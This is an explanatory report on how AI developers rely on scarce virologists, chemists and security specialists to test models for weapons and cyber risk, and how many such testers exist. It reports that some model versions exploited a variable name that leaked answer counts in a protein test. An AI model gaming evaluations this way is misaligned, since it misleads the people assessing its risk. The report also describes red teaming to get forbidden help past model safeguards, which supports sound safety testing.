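# The shortage of specialists qualified to test AI models for weapons and cyber risk

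## How AI developers use human specialists to test for weapons and cyber risk

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for two kinds of catastrophic misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and help with serious cyberattacks. Software runs much of this testing. The rest depends on virologists, chemists, nuclear specialists, and security professionals who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. These specialists write test questions, take the tests themselves so that their scores can be compared with the model's, question models whose safeguards the developer has removed, and tell the company whether an alarming answer would work.

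The worry arises because some useful knowledge is also dangerous. Help with a failed virology experiment is valuable in vaccine research, but it is also what an amateur trying to make a weapon would lack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, defines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or raises the impact they can achieve. It defines cyber risk in nearly the same way. Lower barriers matter mainly for novices, while greater impact matters mainly for people who already have skills, and most tests measure only one of these effects.

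The legal definition covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers cannot stage such an event as an experiment, so they test models for abilities that would make one more likely.

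### Thresholds and release decisions

A risk threshold is a written description of an ability that requires the developer to act once a model has it. OpenAI sets two, "High" and "Critical", in each area. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human involvement. In cyber, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, and Critical if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need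 them during development.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a threshold for novices and known weapons. For novel weapons, the unusual threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model can substitute for "scarce human expertise", so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number. Those specialists are also the people best placed to judge whether a model can replace them, so the best testers for this threshold are in effect scarce by definition.

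OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category in 2025 because, it said, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, each with a warning score set in advance. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive" with more expensive evidence, such as expert consultation or laboratory studies. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. Anthropic described a similar process in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests). In-house specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination.

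Test scores alone seldom settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI uses some tests to help rule a threshold out, but does not treat a high score as proof that the model has reached it. The company also treats any single round of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, as a lower bound on what the model can do. In August 2026, test results and expert assessments of the unreleased Astra model left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical cyber ability, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had reached that level, but it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced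 cyber abilities to a group of testers first.

### The jobs specialists do

Specialists do seven distinct jobs in this process, and one person may do several.

| Job | What the specialist does | Model involved |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Works out who might cause harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck | None |
| Writing benchmark questions | Sets and checks questions or tasks that have a scoring rule | None |
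| Supplying an expert baseline | Sits the same test as the model | None |
| Expert probing | Uses the model freely on realistic tasks, then rates how much it would help a novice or an expert | Usually without safeguards |
| Grading uplift studies | Marks work that people produced with and without the model | Usually without safeguards |
| Red teaming safeguards | Plays the adversary and tries to get forbidden help past refusals and filters | With safeguards |
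| Reviewing methods | Examines the developer's test design and evidence, and recommends changes | Often none directly |

Threat modelling determines what the rest of the testing measures. To prepare for models that might reach its Critical biological threshold, OpenAI brought together 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and others working in science and biosecurity for two days. They helped the company define the main bottlenecks, including novel design and hands-on laboratory help, and choose evaluations to monitor them.

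The hard part of writing a biology benchmark is capturing tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. For one set of questions, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to transcribe procedures they had personally used, and to change several steps in any that came from a publication. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result. After independent review, the set contained 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its warning level. With only twelve people, that level depends on roughly the third-best score. On a separate troubleshooting test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, 36 virologists averaged only 22.1%.

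Some newer tests, in which a model must predict unpublished laboratory results, have no human score. OpenAI set provisional warning levels for these tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing the levels was difficult.

Red teaming, which tests whether a user could get dangerous help from the finished product, is easy to confuse with expert probing, which tests whether the model can give such help at all. The term "red team" came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, where, as CSET (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) explained in 2025, it has a fairly settled meaning: people with offensive skills try to get into a particular system. In AI the meaning is looser, and people often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*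 (2025) separates red teaming and probing by purpose. Red teaming stress-tests specific safeguards and supplies data for new evaluations. In probing, specialists bring their own scenarios to the model and record their judgments in a structured survey. For GPT-5, a panel did this in biology with a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. The panel rated the model's uplift, meaning how much better someone performs with it than without it, for an expert like themselves and for a novice.

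Developers don't consistently follow OpenAI's distinction between red teaming and probing. Anthropic uses "expert red teaming" for an exercise that OpenAI would class as probing, in which more than a dozen biology specialists and two chemistry specialists worked with a helpful-only Claude Mythos Preview. They rated its uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3. OpenAI itself used the term just as broadly in the past. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists both stress-testing safeguards and adding domain expertise to risk assessments among the purposes of red teaming. So when a developer says only that experts red-teamed a model, readers can't tell whether they tested its knowledge or its safeguards.

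Developers need specialists to grade uplift studies, because a grader who missed technical gaps in participants' work would make the model seem far more dangerous than it is. Anthropic gave PhD biologists with no weapons background 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. Six had only the internet and twelve had Mythos Preview. The grading scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The group with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the internet group, though nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, ten participants drew up longer plans with the model's help, and outside specialists found technical gaps in even the best plans.

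Specialists who review a developer's testing methods may never test the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major laboratories could repeat that experiment, so third-party assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their feedback. Anthropic has outsiders review some of its published risk reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

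### One release, stage by stage

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a model called Heron. Nine months before the release, it asks a handful of virologists, chemists and security researchers where would-be attackers usually fail. The virologists reply that recipes are easy to find, but novices fail in the lab when something goes wrong and they cannot tell why. Without a virologist to ask, the company would probably test textbook recall because it is easy to test. Heron would score well, but the company would learn little about its weapons risk.

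Specialists next write 150 troubleshooting problems, colleagues check them, and fifteen other specialists take the test to provide a baseline. If the company cannot find those fifteen, it can still score Heron, say at 45%, but it cannot tell whether that is the level of a student or a laboratory head.

As training ends, developers run the automated tests on several versions of the model. This stage hardly needs a specialist, which is much of why it appeals to companies that release models often. But the results can mislead, because developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal can look like ignorance. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI scored Astra at 63% as answered and at 90% with refusals counted as successes. Whether Astra reached the 80% warning level therefore depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

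Heron scores above its warning level, and the safety committee asks for a deep dive. Twelve biologists probe a helpful-only version, graders mark an uplift trial, and security researchers have the model attack real software in a sealed laboratory. The security researchers have to judge whether a break-in counts. When OpenAI ran such a test on Astra, the model broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but the supervising experts then determined that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Without people able to spot the difference, the first result would have been mistaken for a break-in of the public version. If no specialists are free for the deep dive, the committee has only its automated scores. It can treat Heron as over the threshold to be safe, as OpenAI has done with models it could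 not clear, and accept the delay and extra restrictions, or it can release Heron on evidence it has already found insufficient.

The committee then has to read the ratings. Suppose nine of the twelve biologists rate Heron's uplift at 2 out of 4 and three give it the full 4. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview, a median of 2 is a meaningful signal of help with known weapons, and top marks from a third of the panel are a meaningful signal for novel ones. Heron is one vote short. A committee without a biologist to question the three dissenters cannot tell whether they saw something the others missed. (For Mythos Preview itself the median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.)

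The company now adds refusals and filters, and red teamers attack them. The red teamers need to be able to get past the safeguards and to recognise whether the output is dangerous. In cyber, part of that assessment can be automated because an exploit either runs or fails, and OpenAI used an automated exploit benchmark to grade the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Biological answers can't be checked as quickly. A red team with no biologist can show that Heron produced forbidden text, but it may report nonsense as dangerous or miss a short, correct hint. Weaknesses may remain even when red teamers find none, because, as CSET pointed out, red teaming cannot prove their absence.

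Last, an outside reviewer checks the evidence before leadership decides whether to release the model and the company publishes its system card. Flaws in test design sometimes go unnoticed at first. In one protein test, OpenAI discovered that a variable's name had revealed how many of the candidate answers were correct, and that some versions of the model had picked up on it. Without a reviewer who knows both the science and the testing, such a flaw can remain undetected when leadership makes its decision. Two months later the company upgrades Heron, and if the change is large enough, much of the work has to be repeated.

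### The argument about scarcity

These jobs get harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that as a model's reasoning improved, people would need more knowledge to judge the risk of its outputs correctly. By April 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that its judgments of its models' capabilities relied increasingly on subjective assessment, because the models had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. It later called its assessment of Mythos 5 against the novel-weapons threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

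The argument that a shortage of specialists weakens safety testing starts from this dependence. Testing needs rare expertise, and few people who have it also know how to test models and are free to take the work. Each specialist therefore gets too little time with each model, and the tests stay shallow. Developers go back to the same individuals and firms, so the same habits and blind spots recur across releases and companies. With so few qualified people, developers also end up relying on testers with a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias their judgment, whether or not it does. Some of these steps could be wrong even if others are right. Release schedules may limit the depth of testing more than the number of specialists does. Returning testers also learn a system's weak points, which OpenAI counts as a benefit of its long relationships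 with red-teaming firms. Ahmad and colleagues presented outside experts as a remedy for conflicts of interest, arguing that such experts are independent of the developer. That independence depends partly on who pays them and on what terms. The whole argument is weaker if benchmarks, novice trials or automated attackers can do the specialists' work.

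## What makes a tester qualified, and what a shortage means

Accreditation for people who test AI models is still in its early stages, so in practice whoever hires a tester decides whether they are qualified. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described how its members use outside testers. It wrote that experts who "combine rigorous capability elicitation skills with deep domain knowledge remain scarce", and called professionals who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity "a rare combination that requires dedicated training pathways".

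The Forum gave no figures. Its members hire these experts and would notice a shortage, but a shortage of outside testers also gives developers a convenient reason to do most of the testing themselves. Both statements are about a combination of skills. There could be plenty of virologists and plenty of people who are good at getting answers out of language models, but few who are both.

### The parts of a qualification

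"Qualified" covers at least six things: textbook knowledge of the field, tacit knowledge from doing the work, an understanding of how attackers operate, skill at elicitation, permission to see the material, and freedom from employer restrictions and conflicts of interest. A tester can lose the last two by changing jobs, because they depend on circumstances rather than on the tester's knowledge or skill.

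Textbook knowledge is the easiest part of a tester's expertise to check, because universities certify it, but it is also the least useful addition to a test, because models train on the same textbooks. Some developers still define expertise this way. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Microsoft's policy defined an expert as someone educated to PhD level in a related field, and others used labels such as "high-skilled" without explaining them. These policies describe attackers, but a company that hasn't decided what makes an attacker an expert will also struggle to decide which testers are qualified to act as one.

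Understanding attackers is separate from scientific skill. A good virologist knows how to do a procedure properly, but may never have thought about how someone would attempt it with little money and poor equipment while trying to avoid attention. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* that red teams need a deep understanding of the adversary as well as of the domain and the risks.

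Elicitation skill ranges widely. Zhang's scale of technical sophistication puts people who write prompts in an ordinary chat window at the bottom, people who run their own models and build tools around them in the middle, and people who retrain the model itself at the top. Zhang devised the scale for attackers, but it applies to testers too, because a tester with less skill than the attacker will underestimate what the attacker could get from the model.

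Permission can mean a security clearance. The Forum suggested that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or the expertise. But not all weapons-related testing needs a clearance. The research organisation RAND studied biological attack planning without classified information or cleared staff. A capable outsider who tests a model uninvited also takes a legal risk, because, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) noted, the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect good-faith security research.

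An employer's ban on outside work removes a capable person from the pool of testers. A conflict of interest gives other people a reason to discount a tester's verdict, even though it doesn't make the tester less able.

The qualifications a tester needs depend on the job. According to the Forum, someone who repeats a developer's tests needs technical knowledge of AI, domain expertise, a grasp of statistics and independence from the developer. Someone who reviews the developer's overall reasoning needs experience with structured safety arguments. The Forum made its remark about scarce experts when discussing open-ended assessments, in which outsiders design their own tests. Such assessments require strong elicitation skills, domain knowledge, expertise in evaluation methods and experience with threat modelling.

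OpenAI seems to value weapons expertise above AI testing experience when it hires. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, is for someone to lead biological red teaming and review outside researchers' findings. It lists at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, deep expertise in biosafety or a related subject, an adversarial mindset and excellent judgment with sensitive biological information. Experience with AI safety evaluations or model red teaming is only "nice to have", so OpenAI apparently expects a weapons specialist to learn AI testing on the job. The advertisement mentions background checks but not a security clearance.

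### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The know-how those eight years are meant to provide is largely tacit, and much of the evidence about it comes from the history of weapons programmes. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If specialists can write this knowledge down, developers can train an AI model on it and test for it. If they can't, only someone who has done the work can tell whether the model's advice would succeed.

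In 1952 the United States decided to build a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013). The Livermore team was also trying unfamiliar designs, so a lack of know-how was probably not the only cause. Dennis estimated that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that only 50 people had reached that level even at the height of the Cold War.

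Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a leading source on biological weapons expertise, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarised her main finding that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily become weapons expertise. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, describes a Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists that took about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an existing weapons facility. American scientists, who started without such teachers, recalled needing about two decades. Experience with one disease agent was little help with another. These figures rest on the scientists' memories, but both programmes suggest that weapons expertise takes years to acquire, even for trained scientists.

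Zhang, drawing on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, distinguishes experts, who have practical experience of weapons development, from "sub-experts", who have advanced knowledge of a discipline but no such experience. The American biological weapons programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, so nearly every working virologist is a sub-expert, and almost none of the biologists who test AI models are experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley added that nobody now has the authority to say what is feasible in biological weapons, whereas nuclear-armed states still employ people who can say what is feasible in nuclear weapons.

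Much of the testing doesn't require people who meet the strict standard. Many test questions concern ordinary laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and a civilian virologist has the right experience for those. The experience that civilians lack matters more for steps that have no civilian counterpart.

Even veterans of weapons programs can misjudge how hard a weapon is to make when they answer quickly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce a certain biological weapon, and the scientist first said it would be easy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley then asked the scientist to describe the whole process. At each stage the scientist thought of something else the group would have to know, and finally decided it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. A specialist who rates a model's uplift after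 a free-ranging conversation might therefore give a different rating after going through the plan step by step. Even a developer that finds a qualified specialist could get an unreliable rating by asking for a quick judgment.

Hands-on practitioners can also correct general advisers. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on these programmes, and the author's reply describes how practical knowledge reduced alarm over a disputed bird flu experiment. An American biosecurity advisory board at first opposed publishing the experiment, but reversed its decision after important details came out at a World Health Organization meeting of researchers who worked with flu viruses.

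Some tacit knowledge stops being tacit over time. Dennis described how PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but was later done by a machine that laboratories could buy. *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) argued that information technology has partly eroded other aspects of tacit knowledge. Text may erode it less than video does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest randomised trial of novices doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory, people with and without language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

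### How the requirements multiply

Together, these requirements can exclude almost everyone in a field, even if each one excludes no more than 90% of the remaining candidates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field has 10,000 scientists and 10% of them have relevant hands-on experience, which leaves 1,000. If 30% of those may take outside work, 300 remain. If 20% of the 300 can pass vetting, 60 remain. If 10% of the 60 can elicit a model's capabilities well, the field has six qualified testers.

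This multiplication assumes that the requirements are independent, so that a scientist who is free to take outside work is as likely as other experienced scientists to pass vetting or to be good with models. The requirements are probably correlated. Scientists who already advise governments may be both free to consult and easy to vet. If half of the 300 could pass vetting, and a fifth of those were good with models, 30 people would remain. The correlation could also be negative. If the people who are easiest to vet work in government laboratories that forbid outside work, perhaps only 5% of the 300 could pass vetting, which would leave 15 people, of whom one or two would be good with models.

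Suppose that, of the 1,000 experienced scientists, 300 are free to take outside work, 200 can pass vetting and 100 can elicit a model's capabilities well. Anywhere from zero to 100 of them could meet all three conditions, depending on how far the groups overlap. Measuring the supply therefore requires counting the people who meet all three, because separate surveys of each condition wouldn't show the overlap.

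Rates for a whole field can also be misleading. A survey might find that 30% of a field's 10,000 scientists are allowed to take outside work, but the share could be much lower among the 1,000 with relevant experience if many of them work in restricted laboratories.

### Four borderline testers

The calculation also treats every requirement as something a person either meets or doesn't, and real candidates are harder to classify.

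A virologist who has never used a language model can already write benchmark questions, supply an expert baseline and grade protocols. Their judgment is less reliable when they probe a model themselves. They may give up after a poor answer that a better prompt would have improved, and so underrate the model. They may also overrate how much it would help a novice, because a question in precise technical language may draw a better answer than a novice would get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* raises the related concern that people often read benchmark scores as a sign of how useful a model is to novices, even though experts write the questions in technical terms. Some training in prompting would help with the first mistake, but the second is harder to correct because a virologist can't easily set aside technical vocabulary.

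A skilled prompter who doesn't know biology may get past a model's safeguards but be unable to judge the answer. Language models are making up for some of that missing knowledge, at least on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for such tasks, and according to Zhang's summary, those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. A prompter could therefore ask a second model to check the first, but would have no way to notice if both made the same mistake.

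A retired weapons inspector knows about real weapons programmes and how they failed, which hardly any working scientist does. Some of that knowledge will be out of date. An inspector who remembers when a technique required exceptional manual skill may rate it as a serious obstacle for an attacker, although laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Inspecting weapons work is also different from doing it. The inspector would be most useful for threat modelling, alongside someone who works in a laboratory today.

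The last case is a winner of hacking contests who has never attacked a real network. In the common "capture the flag" format, contestants look for a weakness that the organisers have planted. The Forum advised people who review cyber tests to ask whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and an employer could ask the same about a contestant. A real network may have no weakness to find, and defenders may be watching. The winner can probably judge whether a model's exploit works, but is less able to judge whether the model could complete an attack on a company that is actively defending itself. Professional penetration testers learn to judge this by attacking real networks under rules agreed with the owner.

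### Can teams pool the missing skills?

Each of these people lacks something that a colleague could supply. Perhaps a developer can put a virologist, a prompter and someone who understands attackers on one team instead of finding rare individuals who can do everything. Weapons programmes worked this way, since no one person had all the skills. In the invented example, 60 scientists have the experience, the freedom and the vetting, but only six of them can elicit well. If AI specialists did the eliciting, the field could supply up to 60 teams.

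Sinha and colleagues recommended something similar for cyber, based on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but they left out standard stages of a cyber engagement, such as scanning and vulnerability analysis. The recommendation concerned attacks on AI systems rather than attacks carried out with them, but testers of a model's hacking ability also need both cyber and AI red-teaming skills.

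*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, provides a rough test of pooling expertise, although it was designed for another purpose. Twelve three-person teams had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had a 2023 language model. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with language model experience. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for viability from 1 to 9.

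The mixed teams averaged 3.5 without a model and 3.3 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results only partly support pooling expertise. Two extra teams, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, scored lower, at 2.1 and 1.3. However, the highest score, 5.2, went to a team of language model specialists with no biological or operational experience.

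Mouton and colleagues attributed that team's success to careful reading of published research rather than skill with models. The team also had an easier review, because only four specialists scored its plan and they did not hold the formal group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A cut of that size would have put it behind the best mixed team, which scored 5.1. With only one such team, and models that are now obsolete, the result is weak evidence about prompters in general. A broader and more useful finding is that the make-up of a team seemed to affect its score more than access to a model did. A list of a team's skills is a poor guide to how well it will do.

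Adding someone with language model experience to a team did not guarantee good elicitation either. One of the two models refused so many questions that most of the teams using it used the internet instead. Testers who use a helpful-only model avoid this problem. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, which could have hidden a real effect of the models.

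Pooling tacit knowledge is harder than pooling facts. A virologist has to notice when an answer is nearly right and tell the prompter what to ask next, but may not be able to explain why. Reviewers in the discussion published by Eden and colleagues stressed that such knowledge depends on people working closely together and starts to drift when an organisation changes or breaks up. A developer that disbands its testing team after one release would therefore have to rebuild this knowledge for the next. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that secrecy restricted the spread of knowledge inside covert weapons programmes, and testers who cannot discuss their work freely with each other would face a milder form of the same problem.

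A team can't pool permission or independence the way it can pool knowledge of virology. Everyone who sees classified material needs a clearance, and an independent colleague doesn't remove another member's conflict of interest. Teams can therefore make up for a shortage of people with combined skills, but not for a shortage of people who are independent and allowed to do the work. In the example, the other 940 scientists with hands-on experience remain unavailable, and the AI specialists who join the 60 teams need vetting too.

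### Three kinds of shortage

When a developer says it can't find enough testers, it may mean that too few suitable people exist, that too few will work for the pay and terms on offer, or that too few are allowed to do the work. A remedy for one of these shortages may not help with the others.

If there are too few qualified people, the remedy is to train more, because in the short run higher pay mostly moves the same people between employers. How long training takes depends on what is missing. Teaching a virologist to use a model well should be much quicker than teaching virology to someone who is skilled only at prompting, and training nuclear weapons designers took a decade. Existing knowledge can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear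 weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Eden and colleagues recalled that after a wave of post-Cold War retirements, the United States had trouble reproducing a material for its missile warheads. Recording what retiring specialists know, and pairing them with younger ones, is therefore part of the remedy.

If enough qualified people exist but too few will take the work, the developer has to make a better offer, which might mean more money, shorter commitments or the right to publish. Training more specialists would do little, because they could take the same better jobs elsewhere. An economist might not call this a shortage, since the employer could end it by paying more. But outside testing organisations may not be able to pay more, and the Forum listed sustainable funding for them among the problems still to solve.

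Training and higher pay will not help much where employers, security rules or the law prevent willing specialists from testing. Governments could vet people faster or lend staff who already hold clearances, and employers could agree to release scientists for a few weeks a year. Sinha and colleagues proposed that organisations give reasonable legal protection to people who test their systems in good faith.

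In the invented example, if the requirements are independent, letting every experienced scientist take outside work would alone raise the number of qualified testers from six to 20. Successfully vetting all of them instead would raise it to 30, and teaching all of them to elicit well would raise it to 60. Doing all three would raise it to the limit of 1,000, and only then would the field need more scientists with hands-on experience.

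The Forum's statements describe a lack of people with the right combination of skills, but posts can also go unfilled for other reasons. A developer could start to tell the causes apart by raising the pay to see who applies, and by recording whether candidates dropped out because they lacked experience, had a better offer, or could not get permission.

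## How many qualified specialists there are in biology, chemistry, nuclear work and cyber

Nobody publishes a count of the people who could test an AI model for weapons or cyber risk. Governments and professional bodies do count related groups, such as people allowed to handle dangerous pathogens, laboratories that can identify chemical agents, and computer security workers. Each count includes many people who would make poor testers and omits some who would make good ones. The counts still help show whether a field lacks suitable people, or whether those people won't take the work or aren't allowed to.

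### Biology

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20,000 microbiologists in the United States and does not count virologists separately. A narrower count is the 8,902 people who, at the end of 2024, had approval from the US Federal Select Agent Program to handle the agents it regulates. These are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin.

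The programme approves people for access without testing their laboratory skills. Before each approval, the FBI searches electronic records for anything that would legally bar the applicant, and in 2024 it found such a bar for 18 people. Everyone with access needs approval, so the 8,902 include technicians and junior staff as well as senior scientists.

Many of them also work on problems that have little to do with weapons that could kill people. The list includes diseases of crops and livestock, such as bacterial wilt and African swine fever. Of the 230 organisations registered with the programme, 29% belong to state or local government, and many of these are probably public health laboratories that identify pathogens in samples. Just over half of the 230 (119) are registered for "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Only eight are approved to work at biosafety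 level 4, the highest level of containment.

The programme's annual report gives no head count for these narrower groups. The average organisation has about 39 approved people, which gives a crude estimate of about 4,600 at the 119 Tier 1 organisations and about 310 at the eight with the highest containment. Both estimates could be far too low, because the large laboratories probably employ more approved people than average, or far too high, because many of those people never handle the most dangerous agents.

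The count also leaves out some good candidates. It covers only the United States, and an approval lapses after three years unless the holder renews it, so many retired scientists drop out. A virologist who has spent a career on seasonal influenza could explain why a virus culture had failed, but needs no approval because seasonal influenza isn't on the list. People who design proteins on a computer don't need one either, although their expertise matters for judging whether a model could help create something new.

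Developers need far fewer than 8,902 biologists for any one test. SecureBio's troubleshooting test used 36 virologists as its baseline, OpenAI brought 25 specialists to its two-day workshop, and Anthropic had more than a dozen biology specialists probe Mythos Preview. If only one in twenty of the 8,902 had suitable laboratory experience, those 445 people could still staff all three exercises several times over. The United States therefore probably has enough biologists for ordinary laboratory questions. If a developer can't find them, the more likely reason is that qualified people won't accept its terms or their employers won't release them.

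Employers' rules on outside work matter most for the scarcest experience, which is work at the highest containment level (level 4). Academic institutions make up 36% of the registered organisations, and universities often let their scientists consult for a limited number of days. Federal bodies make up only 13%, but they are five of the eight organisations with level 4 containment; two of the others are academic and one is a private non-profit. A company looking for someone with level 4 experience will therefore often be dealing with a government employee, who usually needs permission for outside work.

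For the hardest judgments, the number of qualified people is the limit. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to world-leading specialists, and Anthropic gives a number in the hundreds as an example. Hardly any working biologists have experience of a weapons programme. Higher pay would not produce more of either group in the few months before a model's release. The number of organisations that do related work has also fallen. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 of them withdrew from the Select Agent Program, and the total rose only in 2022 (by one) and 2024 (by four).

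### Chemistry

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts around 85,000 chemists in the United States. Most of them develop products or check their quality, and no public figure shows how many know about chemical weapons. The best available count is of laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, designates laboratories to test samples from inspections and suspected attacks. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries in March 2026. Four were temporarily suspended, which left 25 that could receive real samples.

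Designation is a much stricter credential than an American pathogen approval. A laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests. It must also have earned three A's, or two A's and a B, in its three most recent tests. Between 2023 and 2025, several laboratories on the list received a C, and one received a D.

These tests show that a laboratory's staff can process a sample, identify the chemicals in it and document the result. Making a weapon is different work, and a chemist who can recognise a chemical agent and knows what happens to it in the environment may never have synthesised one in quantity. The grade also applies to the whole laboratory, so a developer couldn't use it to judge a particular employee. The 29 laboratories aren't the whole network, because OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation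 runs a separate scheme for biomedical samples such as blood. A laboratory can belong to both schemes, so adding the two lists would count some laboratories twice.

No public count exists of the chemists who work in these laboratories. If each of the 29 had between ten and fifty chemists with relevant experience, which is only a guess, the world total would be between 290 and 1,450. An American developer could reach few of them. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. China and Russia have two each, and Iran has one. The only two in the United States are an Army centre and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons.

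Nationality can matter even for a job inside a company. Cyber Daily reported that when OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks in early 2026, it accepted only a "US person" under American export-control rules, which means a citizen, a permanent resident, or someone admitted as a refugee or granted asylum. A chemist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, would usually be ineligible however well qualified. The designated laboratories also work for the OPCW under strict confidentiality agreements. A chemist bound by one may still be able to discuss chemistry in general, but the agreement could rule out the most useful examples.

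The workers who destroyed the United States' declared chemical weapons stockpile are one other group that has handled these weapons directly, some for years. They finished in July 2023, which freed them for other work. They know how to store, handle and dismantle the weapons safely. Like weapons inspectors, they would be more useful for threat modelling than for judging a synthesis.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seems to have decided to recruit from the wider chemistry profession. Its *Chemist* advertisement is for a post that involves testing models for chemical weapons risk. The minimum requirements include a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of further research experience and a thorough understanding of the chemical weapons treaty. Knowledge of defence against chemical agents and familiarity with how developers build AI models are preferred but not required.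 DeepMind also accepts classified or internal reports in place of published papers, so it would clearly like applicants from national security work but doesn't depend on them.

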